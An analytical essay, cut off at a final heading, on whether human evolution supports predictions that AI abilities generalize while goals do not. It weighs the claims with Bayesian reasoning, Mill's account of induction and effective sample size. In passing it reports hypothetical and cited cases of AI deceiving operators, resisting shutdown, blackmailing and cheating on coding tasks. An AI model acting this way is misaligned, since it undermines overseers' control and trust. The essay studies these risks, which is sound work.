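# How much a single evolutionary precedent can support conclusions about AI generalization

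## The argument from human evolution and how strong its conclusion is meant to be

Natural selection is the only process that has undisputedly produced general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems in almost any field. It did so in humans, who do not mainly aim to leave copies of their genes, even though selection favoured whatever left more copies. People who write about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from this evolutionary precedent that a trained system's abilities will carry over to new conditions but the goals its developers intended will not. Some of these writers offer the precedent as an illustration of what could happen. Others offer it as the best evidence anyone has of what will happen, which is a much stronger claim to base on one example.

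### Selection and training

Natural selection occurs when animals of one species differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others in their environment. Those variants have higher fitness and grow more common, without any animal trying to bring this about. Suppose moths with one version of a gene leave three surviving offspring each, moths with another version leave four, and both breed true. If the two start out equally common, the second makes up about 88% of the population after seven generations, because (4/3)^7 is roughly 7.5.

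Genes also spread through relatives, who carry many of the same ones. An animal shares on average half its genes with its own child and a quarter with a full sibling's child. If it gives up one child of its own and thereby saves three nieces, more copies of its genes survive on average, since three quarters is more than a half. Inclusive genetic fitness counts both the animal's own offspring and the extra offspring it makes possible for relatives, weighted by how closely related they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out that the success of Darwin's explanation depends on what "fitness" means. The concept has philosophical problems, but the argument about AI needs only this rough measure.

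AI training adjusts numbers, whereas natural selection sorts genes. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Developers choose a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the network did on an example, such as by guessing the wrong next word. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply, then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θ becomes θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the parameters, L is the loss and η is the step size. Training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. In reinforcement learning, developers score the system's actions with a reward, and the updates make well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers pick the score and the examples, but nobody writes an aim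 into the network, and the updates produce whatever parameters happen to do well.

A trained network may itself search, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) supplied the usual vocabulary for this in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it does no searching, although its designer did. Gradient descent searches through settings of the parameters, and they call it the base optimizer. If the resulting network also searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them, they call it a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below"), and the standard by which it chooses is its mesa-objective. In plainer terms,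 selection or training is the outer process, and the learning and planning that the resulting brain or network then does is the inner process. Selection built the human brain over many generations. Within one lifetime, that brain makes plans and learns from reward and from its own mistaken predictions. Plants have no such inner process and only carry out routines that selection favoured.

Generalization is how a trained system behaves in conditions unlike those of its training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with a maze. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red, so "go to doors" and "go to red things" earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a door, or it may head just as skilfully for a red object. If it heads for a red object, its ability to navigate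 has generalized but the intended goal has not.

### Two inferences from one precedent

The first inference concerns abilities.

1. Selection shaped human ancestors on the problems of their own environment, such as finding food and raising children.
2. Once general intelligence appeared, human abilities spread far beyond those problems, and fast by the standards of selection. Nobody had to breed generations of rocket engineers before the Moon landing.
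3. AI training resembles selection in the way that matters: an outer process that keeps whatever performs well can come upon general ability, and general ability carries over to tasks outside training.
4. So the abilities of a sufficiently capable AI system will spread quickly into fields in which nobody trained it.

The second concerns goals.

1. Selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not mainly aim at it, even now that they understand it. They eat for pleasure and use contraception.
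3. AI training resembles selection here too: the outer process scores behaviour and does not install an aim directly.
4. So an AI system trained on some objective will not aim at that objective once conditions change.

Together, the two conclusions predict a "sharp left turn", a moment when an AI's abilities spread quickly to new domains but its intended goals do not. In both inferences, the third premise extends the comparison to AI. The earlier premises are claims about biology, and critics contest some of those too, for instance by denying that selection ever had a single target. Other critics hold that anyone who knows how training works learns nothing more from the precedent.

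The word "will" in each conclusion can express claims of very different strength. For goals, the possibility claim is that a system's goals can differ from what the outer process selected for. The frequency claim is that they usually do, so developers should expect it unless they take some special measure. The magnitude claim is that they differ by a stated, large amount, for example enough that a capable system would act against its developers' most basic interests. The frequency claim would be true and the magnitude claim false if nearly every trained system drifted a little from its objective but never did serious harm. If one system in a thousand drifted disastrously while the rest kept to their objectives, the frequency claim would be false even though some drift was large.

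Opponents of the argument tend to attack its stronger forms. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks a version that concludes, without qualification, that AIs do not share the goal people gave them. The essay does not object to the claim that such a mismatch is possible, which it calls "the weakest possible conclusion", but it complains that people want to go much further.

### What each author claims

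Hubinger and colleagues make the most modest use of the precedent. They write that, to a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, while human brains run goal-directed searches of their own and humans tend not to care how common their alleles (their variants of genes) are in the population. When people do something new in pursuit of their own objectives, they can therefore do very badly by the standard of fitness, and deciding not to have children is "a possible example". In a footnote, they call the comparison only "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and warn that it will not stand up to intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows by example that something can occur, so they are making a hedged version of the possibility claim. They also say that a learned objective and the training objective could differ by any amount outside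 the training conditions, but that too concerns what could happen. They separately discuss when a mismatch is likely, in terms of the task and the training method. They hoped to replace an older name for learned optimizers, "optimization daemons", which had grown out of discussions of humans and evolution, because it carried anthropomorphic connotations.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relied on the precedent much more heavily in June 2022, in the numbered list of dangers now published as MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. In item 16, which concerns only goals, he argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not give the system an aim of pursuing that loss function in changed conditions. He cites the human case as evidence, writing that "it is what happened in the only case we know about", and adds that he sees deep theoretical reasons to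 expect the same result again. He directs this frequency claim against proposals that assume enough optimization on a simple concept yields a system that aims at exactly that concept.

In items 21 and 22, Yudkowsky argues that abilities and goals should diverge. Wrong beliefs lead to wrong predictions, which training penalizes, so the outer process pushes every system towards much the same accurate picture of the world. But nothing comparable corrects a goal that agrees with the loss function on the training cases and departs from it elsewhere. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why hominid abilities eventually extended to Moon landings while hominid aims lost much of their connection to reproductive fitness, and he expects the same of any outer process on the order of natural selection or gradient descent. He calls this the central result: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once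 capabilities start to generalize far." Alignment here means the match between what a system aims at and what the outer process was optimizing for.

Item 15 of *AGI Ruin* argues that the link between human goals and fitness broke late. Yudkowsky estimates that farming arrived roughly 40,000 years into a 50,000-year human takeoff, and says the link did not break then. It broke later, when contraception, other new technology, more self-reflection and faster cultural change arrived together, far too quickly for selection to respond. He expects many AI alignment problems to appear in the same way, at about the same time as each other and just after a sharp gain in ability. He also expects some readers to object that gradient descent differs from selection, and he recommends scepticism towards anyone who gives little weight to "our one data point". These items don't measure how far human goals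 have moved. The list's conclusion that a mismatch would be lethal relies on other premises, chiefly that a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal has reason to disempower people, and that humanity gets no second attempt after the first critical failure.

Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, named the sharp left turn later in 2022 in *A central AI alignment problem*. A later review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces the idea to Yudkowsky's list and treats Soares's post as an elaboration of it. Soares calls human evolution "the central analogy". He writes that selection favoured apes with high inclusive genetic fitness (IGF), but that this "doesn't make the resulting humans optimize mentally for IGF". The apes ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about fitness. Their descendants can, but they still eat for enjoyment and have invented condoms. To support the inference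 about abilities, he calls humans the "one real example" of intelligence being developed, and notes that they put a sharp kink in measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, in which humans with machines surpass every other animal.

Soares proposes a mechanism as well as citing a precedent. He argues that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and he pictures those lessons as a well that a capable system slides into. The well leaves one parameter free, which is what the system is optimizing for, and he thinks nothing of similar strength pulls that parameter towards what the developers want. *Sharp Left Turn*, a review of the post, says that readers keep missing this mechanism and think he is only observing that abilities have generalized better than goals.

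Soares illustrates his prediction with a fictional company, OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions well, and the training seems to work. Then one system's abilities leap ahead. The training that corrected its reasoning errors still works, but the training to accept shutdown fails, and the system may begin to deceive its operators. Soares's frequency claim is that alignment fails in this way "by default and in predictable practice", which is firmer than Yudkowsky's item 16. His magnitude claim is that the failure ruins the developers' ability to direct the system and breaks the constraints they had placed on it. However, he thinks human developers have a better chance than natural selection had, because they can foresee the difficulty and adjust their training, and his prediction assumes no technical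 solution. He also says that he is summarizing his position "instead of arguing for it", so the post mainly records how strong his conclusion is.

Yudkowsky and Soares presented the argument to general readers in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The evolutionary comparison appears under the heading "You Don't Get What You Train For", and AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* describes it as a cautionary tale against the intuition that selecting for friendly responses will produce friendly AIs. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online companion, gives the example of squirrels, which hoard nuts because they want to, without any idea of winter or genes, since selection could produce that instinct far more easily than a squirrel that plans. The human liking for sugar arose the same way. It was easier to tie pleasure to a taste than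 to a concept such as nutrition, and the taste was a good enough guide in the ancestral environment. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that human desires are "brittle proxies of proxies", which stopped matching the original target when people grew more intelligent and invented new foods.

They put developers in the place of natural selection and expect that any method of growing a superintelligence will probably run into such complications, which is again a claim about how often they occur. Soares stated the claim about size directly on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a small gap between what people pursued and what helped in training "turned into a big difference when we had a technological upgrade".

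The authors do not expect AI to repeat the human outcome in detail. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another companion page, accepts that gradient descent is unlike selection and can reach a much wider range of solutions. It infers that an AI is unlikely to end up with human-style honesty or friendship even if its training environment were just like the human one. The authors therefore use the precedent to predict that a mismatch will occur, but not what it will be. The book's argument for extinction also relies on further claims that developers will find some of the complications hard to detect and repair, and that others will appear only after an AI has reflected on itself or built further AIs.

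### A weak and a strong reading

Readers can draw two different conclusions from the same sentences about apes and contraception. On the weak reading, a drive can keep operating when it no longer serves the purpose it was selected for. Selection produced a taste for sugar because sugar helped our ancestors survive, and the taste persists where sugar does harm. An AI trained to pursue a goal in one setting may likewise behave differently in another, by an amount nobody yet knows. On the strong reading, the human record shows how large that difference will be: human behaviour has broken away from what selection favoured, and an AI will by default end up catastrophically far from what its developers wanted.

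The weak reading makes only the possibility claim and admits not knowing how large the mismatch would be. Hubinger and colleagues go no further than that. The strong reading combines the frequency and magnitude claims. Soares, who describes alignment as predictably falling apart, is most naturally read this way. Many readers have taken Yudkowsky this way too, although in item 16 alone he predicts a mismatch without saying how large it would be.

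Some defenders reply that the argument claims only the weak reading, and that this is enough, because an old drive can produce wholly new behaviour when circumstances change. Blinking is a drive tied to one movement, but curiosity, altruism and the fear of death leave the choice of action to reasoning. For most of history nobody could try to eradicate a disease. Once people learned how diseases spread, they wiped out smallpox within a very short time by evolutionary standards, without any new drive. In the same way, an AI system could start acting very differently even if its goals stayed exactly as training left them.

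Critics who reject the strong reading think human goals have barely changed. People today still understand what motivates the characters in Homer, and an ancient audience would probably have cheered the doctors who ended smallpox. On this view, calling the human case a sharp left turn mistakes new actions for new values. The two sides agree on most of the facts about smallpox and contraception, but they disagree over whether the drift that matters is in what people want or in what their wants lead them to do.

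## What a single observed case can and cannot show

If humans are a case of mismatch, then selection favoured one thing and produced a generally intelligent animal that mainly pursues others. Critics who think human values have barely changed would reject this description. Even if it is right, this one case would support the possibility, frequency and magnitude claims to very different degrees.

One counterexample is enough to refute a universal claim. Humans refute the claim that an outer process always produces a mind that aims at what the process rewarded, just as one black swan refuted the claim that all swans are white. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI, a pessimist and an optimist agree on this but disagree about what follows. The pessimist calls human evolution "our only example" of an outer process producing general intelligence, and can't see how anyone who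 concedes his point could still allow "we train for X and get X" as a step in a safety plan. The optimist thinks the result depends on what developers train for and how, and that they can learn to predict it and choose their methods accordingly. The counterexample shows that the step needs defending each time someone uses it, but not that the defence will usually fail.

A single case can refute a general claim only if the claim covers that case. The human case refutes the claim that no outer process ever produces a mind with goals that differ from the process's own objective, because that claim covers natural selection. The narrower claim that gradient descent on human-written text never produces such a mind is consistent with the facts about humans, and the human case counts against it only if selection and gradient descent are alike in the ways that matter.

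### How far one case shifts the odds

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another when it is more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio, P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂), measures how strongly the evidence E favours H₁ over H₂. It is the probability of E if H₁ is true, divided by the probability of E if H₂ is true. Multiplying a person's prior odds by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the evidence. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, because the evidence was equally probable under both hypotheses.

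Let q be the fraction of outer processes producing general intelligence that yield minds whose goals differ from what the process selected for. Nobody knows q, so the values below are only illustrative. The one observed case was a mismatch, which had a probability of 0.9 if mismatches are the rule (q = 0.9) and 0.5 if they happen half the time (q = 0.5). It therefore favours q = 0.9 by 1.8 to 1, and someone who began with even odds should now be about 64% confident in q = 0.9 (1.8/2.8).

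Other comparisons come out very differently. The same observation favours q = 0.9 over q = 0.01 by 90 to 1. But even q = 1, the hypothesis that fits a mismatch best, beats any rival value by only 1/q, so one case can never favour "always" over "half the time" by more than 2 to 1. It is strong evidence that mismatches are not very rare, and weak evidence about whether they are common or nearly universal. (All this treats the human case as a random draw. It was not quite that, since the people doing the observing are themselves the outcome, and this may bias the sample.)

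Some critics deny that the case shifts the odds at all. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that humanity's sudden rise had causes peculiar to evolution. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. He also imagined a world in which civilization took millions of years to develop, with slow and steady gains in ability, and humans consciously pursued genetic fitness above most other things. Mowshowitz thinks it would be "crazy" for people in that world to expect the same of AI as people in ours, so what we actually observe is evidence.

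Probability theory backs him on this. A person's present confidence in a hypothesis H must equal the average of what it would become after each possible observation, weighted by how probable each observation is:

P(H) = P(E) · P(H | E) + P(not-E) · P(H | not-E)

If one outcome would have lowered an observer's confidence, the other must raise it. Mowshowitz also applies this rule to evidence against his own side. Developers' safety techniques have worked on a variety of existing AI systems. They could have failed, which would have been bad news, so he accepts their success as good news. He gives it little weight, though, because he expects the techniques to fail on more capable systems.

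The test shows which way our beliefs should shift, but not by how much. Suppose two people both expected a mismatch, one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.9. If humans had turned out to be devoted to their genes, that would have favoured the less confident person by 10 to 1. The mismatch we actually observe favours the more confident one by only 1.1 to 1. We can therefore learn very little from an outcome even when the opposite outcome would have been startling. A critic could go further and argue that Mowshowitz's imaginary world is close to impossible on any sensible theory of learning, so its inhabitants would have to discard most of what they believed about how minds improve. If so, the real outcome was almost certain under either hypothesis, and the ratio is close to 1. Pope's claim would have a similar effect if he is right about the causes.

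The imaginary world also differs from ours in both how fast abilities grew and what people want. Slow progress would have counted against the inference about abilities, and humans who sought fitness would have counted against the inference about goals. Someone could find the human case informative about one and nearly useless for the other.

### From one case to an estimate of frequency

The comparison so far has been between single values of q, but a person can instead spread her belief over every value from 0 to 1. If she treats all of them as equally likely (a uniform prior), her average estimate of q is 1/2. After one mismatch, she multiplies the weight on each value by the probability of a mismatch at that value, which is q. Rescaled so that the total is 1, the new density is 2q, and its mean is ∫₀¹ q · 2q dq = 2/3. This is Laplace's rule of succession with s = n = 1. The rule gives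 an estimate of (s + 1)/(n + 2) for the next trial after s occurrences in n trials.

One case nearly rules out very low values of q but does not make very high values likely. Her probability that q is below 0.1 falls from 10% to 1%, while her probability that q is above 0.9 rises only from 10% to 19%.

A single case changes people's views less when those views are firmer. The Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient way to describe such views and has mean a/(a + b). Each mismatch adds 1 to a, and each match adds 1 to b. Someone who started with the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and then saw nine mismatches and nine matches would hold Beta(10, 10).

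| Belief before the human case | Mean of q before | Mean of q after |
|---|---|---|
| No idea: Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Confident that q is near one half: Beta(10, 10) | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Mismatches are probably rare: Beta(1, 9) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Mismatches are probably common: Beta(9, 1) | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The person with the Beta(10, 10) prior would need to see ten mismatches in a row to reach 0.67, while the person with no idea reaches it after one. Two careful people can therefore agree on every fact of human history and still expect quite different things from the next outer process, because most of the difference comes from their priors.

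These estimates apply to processes that share evolution's q, and AI training may not be one of them. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it is, and that otherwise the human case is uninformative and the estimate for AI stays at 1/2. The estimate is then 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55. The human case raises it by 5 percentage points, compared with 17 if AI training were certain to share q. With the Beta(10, 10) prior, the same discount leaves the estimate at about 0.51. Much of the disagreement over whether gradient descent resembles natural selection is about this 0.3 probability. But raising it to 0.9 only brings the uniform-prior estimate to 0.65, so even settling the disagreement in favor of the resemblance would not establish "usually" with much confidence.

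Yudkowsky's warning against discounting the human case is in effect an argument for giving it a lot of weight. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he complains that the observations preferred by people who discount it don't show an outer process producing an inner general intelligence. He is right that humans are the only undisputed case with this feature. But the human case can't settle whether the feature matters more than the training method, which present AI systems share with future ones and humans do not.

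The magnitude claim has weaker support, because calculating how much a quantity varies takes at least two observations. Even if people agreed on a measure of how far human goals have moved, they couldn't tell from humans alone whether the typical outer process produces a tenth of that drift or ten times as much.

### Why one instance sometimes suffices

These results seem to prove too much, because people often generalize from one instance and are right to. John Stuart Mill raised this puzzle in *A System of Logic* (1843). When a chemist reports the properties of a newly discovered substance, people who trust the report expect every sample to behave the same way. If they ask for the experiment to be repeated, it is because they doubt that the chemist did it properly. Yet one reliable witness who had caught and examined a grey crow would outweigh all the black crows ever seen. Mill wrote that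 whoever could explain why one instance is enough in some cases, while a great many are not enough in others, would know more about the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients.

His own answer compares two reports that sounded equally strange to Europeans, one of black swans and one of men with heads beneath their shoulders. Europeans had seen neither for centuries, so they had about the same evidence against each. They were still right to find black swans easier to believe in, because they knew from experience of other animals that colour varies a good deal and the basic arrangement of the body hardly does. So a given number of instances supports a general conclusion more strongly when they belong to a class that has proved uniform in the past.

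Mill gave no formula, but his answer fits the calculation above. Suppose someone knows that nearly every member of a class has some property or nearly none does, but has no idea which. A Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior represents this belief. Its mean is 1/2, as in the earlier calculation, but it rises to 0.99 after a single positive instance. The chemist's audience is in roughly this position, unlike the crow-watchers.

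The strong reading of the human case assumes that the outer processes that produce general intelligence are nearly as uniform as chemical samples, rather than varied like crows. Humans alone can't show this, because establishing uniformity requires comparing cases. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from other animals or smaller trained systems, provided they are separate cases and not many copies of one inheritance. Mill also warned that a record without exceptions supports a universal conclusion only if people would have heard of the exceptions. We wouldn't have heard of intelligent creatures on a distant planet that were devoted to spreading their genes.

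Mill says in a footnote that uniformity need hold only within the class in question, so astronomers could predict the planets even if the weather were pure chance. This helps defenders of the precedent somewhat. If they can pick out a class narrower than all learning systems, such as systems with an outer process strong enough to produce general intelligence, they need to show only that its members turn out alike. Mill thought that whatever is true in one case is true in all cases of a certain description, and that "the only difficulty is, to find what description".

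The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* faces that difficulty. He accepts that the shortest program that does modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) correctly for numbers up to 10¹⁰⁰ would probably handle larger numbers too. But he insists that this claim is specific to one training set, one test and one method of search, and supports no general optimism about training. An optimist can reply that the human result is also specific, to a search by mutation and recombination in one ancestral environment, and supports no general pessimism.

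Deriving a weak induction from stronger ones can also strengthen it. In Mill's example, someone who knows that air has weight and how pressure acts in fluids could predict that the mercury in a barometer will stand at a certain height without ever having seen one. The experiment then also supports the laws behind the prediction. Yudkowsky similarly offers theoretical reasons to expect a mismatch, arguing that the first solutions a limited search finds will score well without aiming at the thing scored. If that is right, the forecast for AI rests mainly on the theory, which needs its own defence, and humans are one case in which its prediction held.

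One case also cannot show which of its features produced the result. Mill's method for finding causes, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive science* describes it, starts with a list of possible causes and eliminates them by comparing cases. In humans, several possible causes occur together: selection acted on reproduction regardless of motives, the genome is too small to hold what a brain learns, and the environment changed very fast. We cannot rule out any of them by looking only at humans.

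### Counting the same case twice

Everyone who has argued that outer processes tend to produce minds with other goals already knew that humans use contraception, and many of them probably got the idea from facts like that. If they then cite humans to confirm it, they risk counting the case twice. If the person who moved from even odds to 64% confidence that q is 0.9 forgets that the 64% already reflects the human case and applies it again, she arrives at 76% without having learned anything new.

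Philosophers of science have argued over a broader version of this problem for centuries. Maher's *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (1988) calls the widespread belief that a theory gets less support from evidence already known when it was proposed the "predictivist thesis", and counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among those who held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts Maher's best-known example. One man watches 99 irregular coin tosses, recites the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another man announces the same hundred results before anyone has tossed the coin, and the first 99 come out as he said. Nearly everyone trusts the second man more about toss 100. The first man needed no special method to recite tosses he had seen, but the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 1 in 2⁹⁹, so the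 second man very probably has a reliable method.

Some philosophers claimed that evidence gives no support at all to a hypothesis built to fit it. Ronald Giere's reason was that such evidence never had a chance of refuting the hypothesis. Colin Howson answered with an urn of black and white tickets. Someone draws many tickets, putting each one back, and uses the share of black ones to estimate the share in the whole urn. The draws support this estimate very well, even though it was built to fit them. *State of the field*, a survey of the debate, finds that predictivists now largely agree that such evidence gives some support, but less than evidence the hypothesis predicted.

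Deborah Mayo calls a test severe if a hypothesis would probably have failed it had the hypothesis been false (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers her account). For example, when someone calculates a class's average exam score, the hypothesis "the class average is x" passes as severe a test as there could be, even though the scores supplied the x. Similarly, the human case establishes that an outer process can produce a mind with goals other than those it selects for, because humans would not be as they are if this were impossible. This holds even though people may well have taken the claim from the human case. The claim that such mismatches usually happen has faced no such test, because if they happened only half the time, there would still have been an even chance of humans turning out as they did.

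Mayo does object to some hypotheses that people form after seeing the data. Her example is a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance, and an investigator could pick them out and present them as findings. The history of life has at least as many features to choose from, so anyone who searches it for a lesson about AI will find several that fit.

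A related puzzle is how facts we already know can support a theory. If a person is already certain of E, then P(E) = 1, and the formula gives P(H | E) = P(H), so E seems to support nothing. Howson proposed using the probabilities a person would have if she did not know E. Mowshowitz's counterfactual test does the same thing informally. But nobody has ever been in that position about humans. People disagree widely about what a well-informed stranger would have expected on first hearing that an outer process had produced a general intelligence somewhere, and the uniform prior is only a stand-in for their answers.

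The opposing view is that it doesn't matter whether a hypothesis came before or after the evidence. Mill himself wrote that fulfilled predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and should not impress scientists. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and that this reason supports the hypothesis, not the prediction. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall agrees that timing doesn't matter, but argues that it does matter whether theorists needed the evidence to build the theory. In his example, the wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists calculate it from the pattern of bright and dark bands that the light makes after passing through two slits. The pattern supports that particular wavelength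 only if there is independent support for the wave theory, and it gives the wave theory itself no additional support.

Yudkowsky's forecast that many alignment failures will arrive together has much the same structure, because he illustrates its timing with the human record. On Worrall's account, that record can support the late and sudden timing only if something else supports the general theory that abilities spread further than goals. Yudkowsky thinks his theoretical reasons do. But he also uses the theory to explain the human case, which suggests that he shaped it at least partly to fit that case. It is hard to judge from outside how independent his reasons are of the human case, and whether the record supports his timing depends largely on that.

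A harsher form of this complaint has come up in the AI debate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares hold a theory that "only ever explains data after the fact". They say that the pair foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then declared their theory compatible with both. They ask for falsifiable predictions about earlier systems, not evidence of a hostile superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares cite such systems, including one that resorted to blackmail and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and write that these cases look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are thoroughly human and so fit a rival theory better. Whoever is right about that, Yudkowsky published his list in 2022 and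 could not have fitted it to systems that developers had yet to build. Nobody can rule out such fitting for humans and contraception, because the behaviour was already known.

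## How many independent cases there are

The calculations so far treated humanity as one case, but the count depends on what qualifies as a case. Only one outer process, evolution, has undisputedly produced a generally intelligent species. If a case is any process that rewarded some behaviour and left a learner with aims of its own, every human childhood counts, and there are billions. Some critics of the evolutionary precedent therefore think its defenders have ignored most of the evidence.

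| Candidate case | What shapes the learner | Rough number | What it could be evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human lineage | Natural selection | One | What happens to abilities and goals when general intelligence first appears |
| Other animals with learning brains | Natural selection | Millions of species | Whether genes can steer a learner, and how it behaves in changed surroundings |
| Human lifetimes | Reward and prediction error in the brain | Billions | What a general learner comes to want, given its rewards |
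| Selectively bred animals | People choosing which animals reproduce | Hundreds of breeds | Whether a deliberate selector can get the temperament it wants |
| Firms and institutions | Competition, law and custom | Millions | Whether rules can make people with their own aims serve another purpose |

The human lineage is the only example of creatures without general intelligence giving rise to creatures with it. A newborn already has a brain that selection built for general learning, so studying more childhoods cannot tell us what happens at that transition. The other cases are mostly relevant to the inference about goals.

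### What related cases are worth

Cases that share a source tend to share peculiarities, and averaging the cases doesn't remove them. For example, a cook who tastes a thousand spoonfuls from one pot learns a lot about that pot but almost nothing about how salty soup usually is.

Suppose someone wants to estimate an average from n cases, each with variance σ². If the cases are independent, the variance of their mean is σ²/n. If every pair of cases has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because part of each error is the same in every case. The n cases therefore fix the average only as well as this many independent ones would:

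n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give as much information as n correlated ones. If every pair of cases has correlation ρ, it equals n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.9, 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones (1,000/900.1). With ρ = 0.1, they are equivalent to about 9.9. As n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 even eight billion cases are equivalent to no more than ten independent ones.

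This changes the estimates of q, the fraction of outer processes that yield minds with goals other than the ones selected for. Someone with no idea about q moved from 0.50 to 0.67 after one mismatch. If she then learned of 1,000 mismatches with ρ = 0.9 instead, she should move only to about 0.68. With ρ = 0.1 she should reach about 0.92. (These figures are rough, since they put the effective sample size straight into Laplace's rule.)

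The value of ρ depends on the question. Suppose 90% of the variation in how closely minds' goals match their rewards is between kinds of mind, and 10% is between individuals of the same kind. Then ρ for two humans is 0.9 when the question is what minds in general are like, and a thousand humans provide little more evidence than one. But if the question is what humans are like, the traits all humans share are part of the answer, and each new person is nearly an independent case. Much of the argument over the billions of human lifetimes is about which question an AI developer needs to answer.

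Species are also not independent data, because they inherit traits from shared ancestors, as the biologist Joseph Felsenstein pointed out in 1985. He imagined 40 species made up of two groups of 20 close relatives. If the groups' two founding ancestors happened to differ in two traits, a plot of all 40 species will show a strong correlation between those traits, even if the traits have changed independently ever since. If the correlation between species is 0.9 within each group and zero across groups, the 40 species provide about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. Felsenstein's remedy was to use the differences between neighbouring branches of the family tree, since changes on separate branches are independent.

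### Animals whose genes had to steer a brain

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, has argued that animals offer a very large number of successes. A brain that learns from reward gets better at whatever its circuits reward, even if it is harmful. Miller imagines an animal of the Cambrian period, about 540 million years ago, whose circuits reward swimming towards larger animals with sharp teeth. It would get better at this until a predator ate it. Animals with more useful circuits left descendants, and Miller concludes that the animals alive today mostly pursue things that help their genes to spread.

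He illustrates the process with a simulation that David Ackley and Michael Littman published in 1991. Each simulated creature had one neural network that chose its actions and another that scored its situation as good or bad. Genes set the starting weights of the action network, which learning then changed, but they fixed the scoring network for life. In the first generations the scoring networks were terrible, so creatures learned to run toward predators and avoid food. Selection took many generations to improve the scoring, after which creatures very quickly learned to survive well.

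If every living species counted as a success, humans would look like an exception and q would be small. But Miller does not judge success by what animals aim at, and he agrees that no animal brain works by calculating its genetic fitness. Animals have separate drives for food, mates and danger, and he thinks a general drive towards fitness would work badly because the feedback comes too late. An animal can't learn which mates are best by watching how its grandchildren turn out, and many invertebrates die before they see any offspring. So every species is a mismatch if judged by its aims, but nearly every surviving species is a match if judged by its behaviour in familiar surroundings, as humans were for most of their history.

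The argument about AI concerns unfamiliar surroundings, where the animal record is less encouraging. Newly hatched sea turtles head for the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea, and on lit coasts many crawl inland towards street lamps. Male jewel beetles in Australia have tried to mate with brown beer bottles. The lineages of insects and reptiles split more than 500 million years ago, so these failures are much closer to independent than failures in two species of ape would be. They support the claim that drives often misfire when conditions change, but they don't show how often, since biologists are more likely to write about a beetle on a bottle than about the many animals that cope with a new environment. Turtles and beetles also aren't general reasoners, so they can't work out that something has gone wrong, as a person who eats too much sugar can.

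Miller points out that we see only the survivors. Animals with badly wrong reward circuits died without descendants, and he says that almost all vertebrate species go extinct within a million years. He concludes that people should be very cautious about getting AI right in the first few attempts. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward system, objects that selection solves every problem by a huge amount of trial and error, whether an engineer would find it easy or extremely hard, so the number of failures is no evidence of how hard the problem is. Byrnes accepts that there might be no shortcut to a good reward system, and calls that an open question.

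The successes are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, suggested that selection settled on drives that were easy enough to instil and good enough for reproduction, after "millions or billions" of attempts with little risk that any one failure would end everything. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, inferred from the same facts that alignment should be easy. Animals get frequent feedback about food, sex and affection within their own lives, so these are easy things for a learner to value. Dai would reply that developers don't choose a target because it is easy. Whether Belrose's inference holds depends on whether what developers want from AI is more like a taste for food or more like a concern for one's great-grandchildren, and evidence from more species would not help to answer that.

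### Billions of human lifetimes

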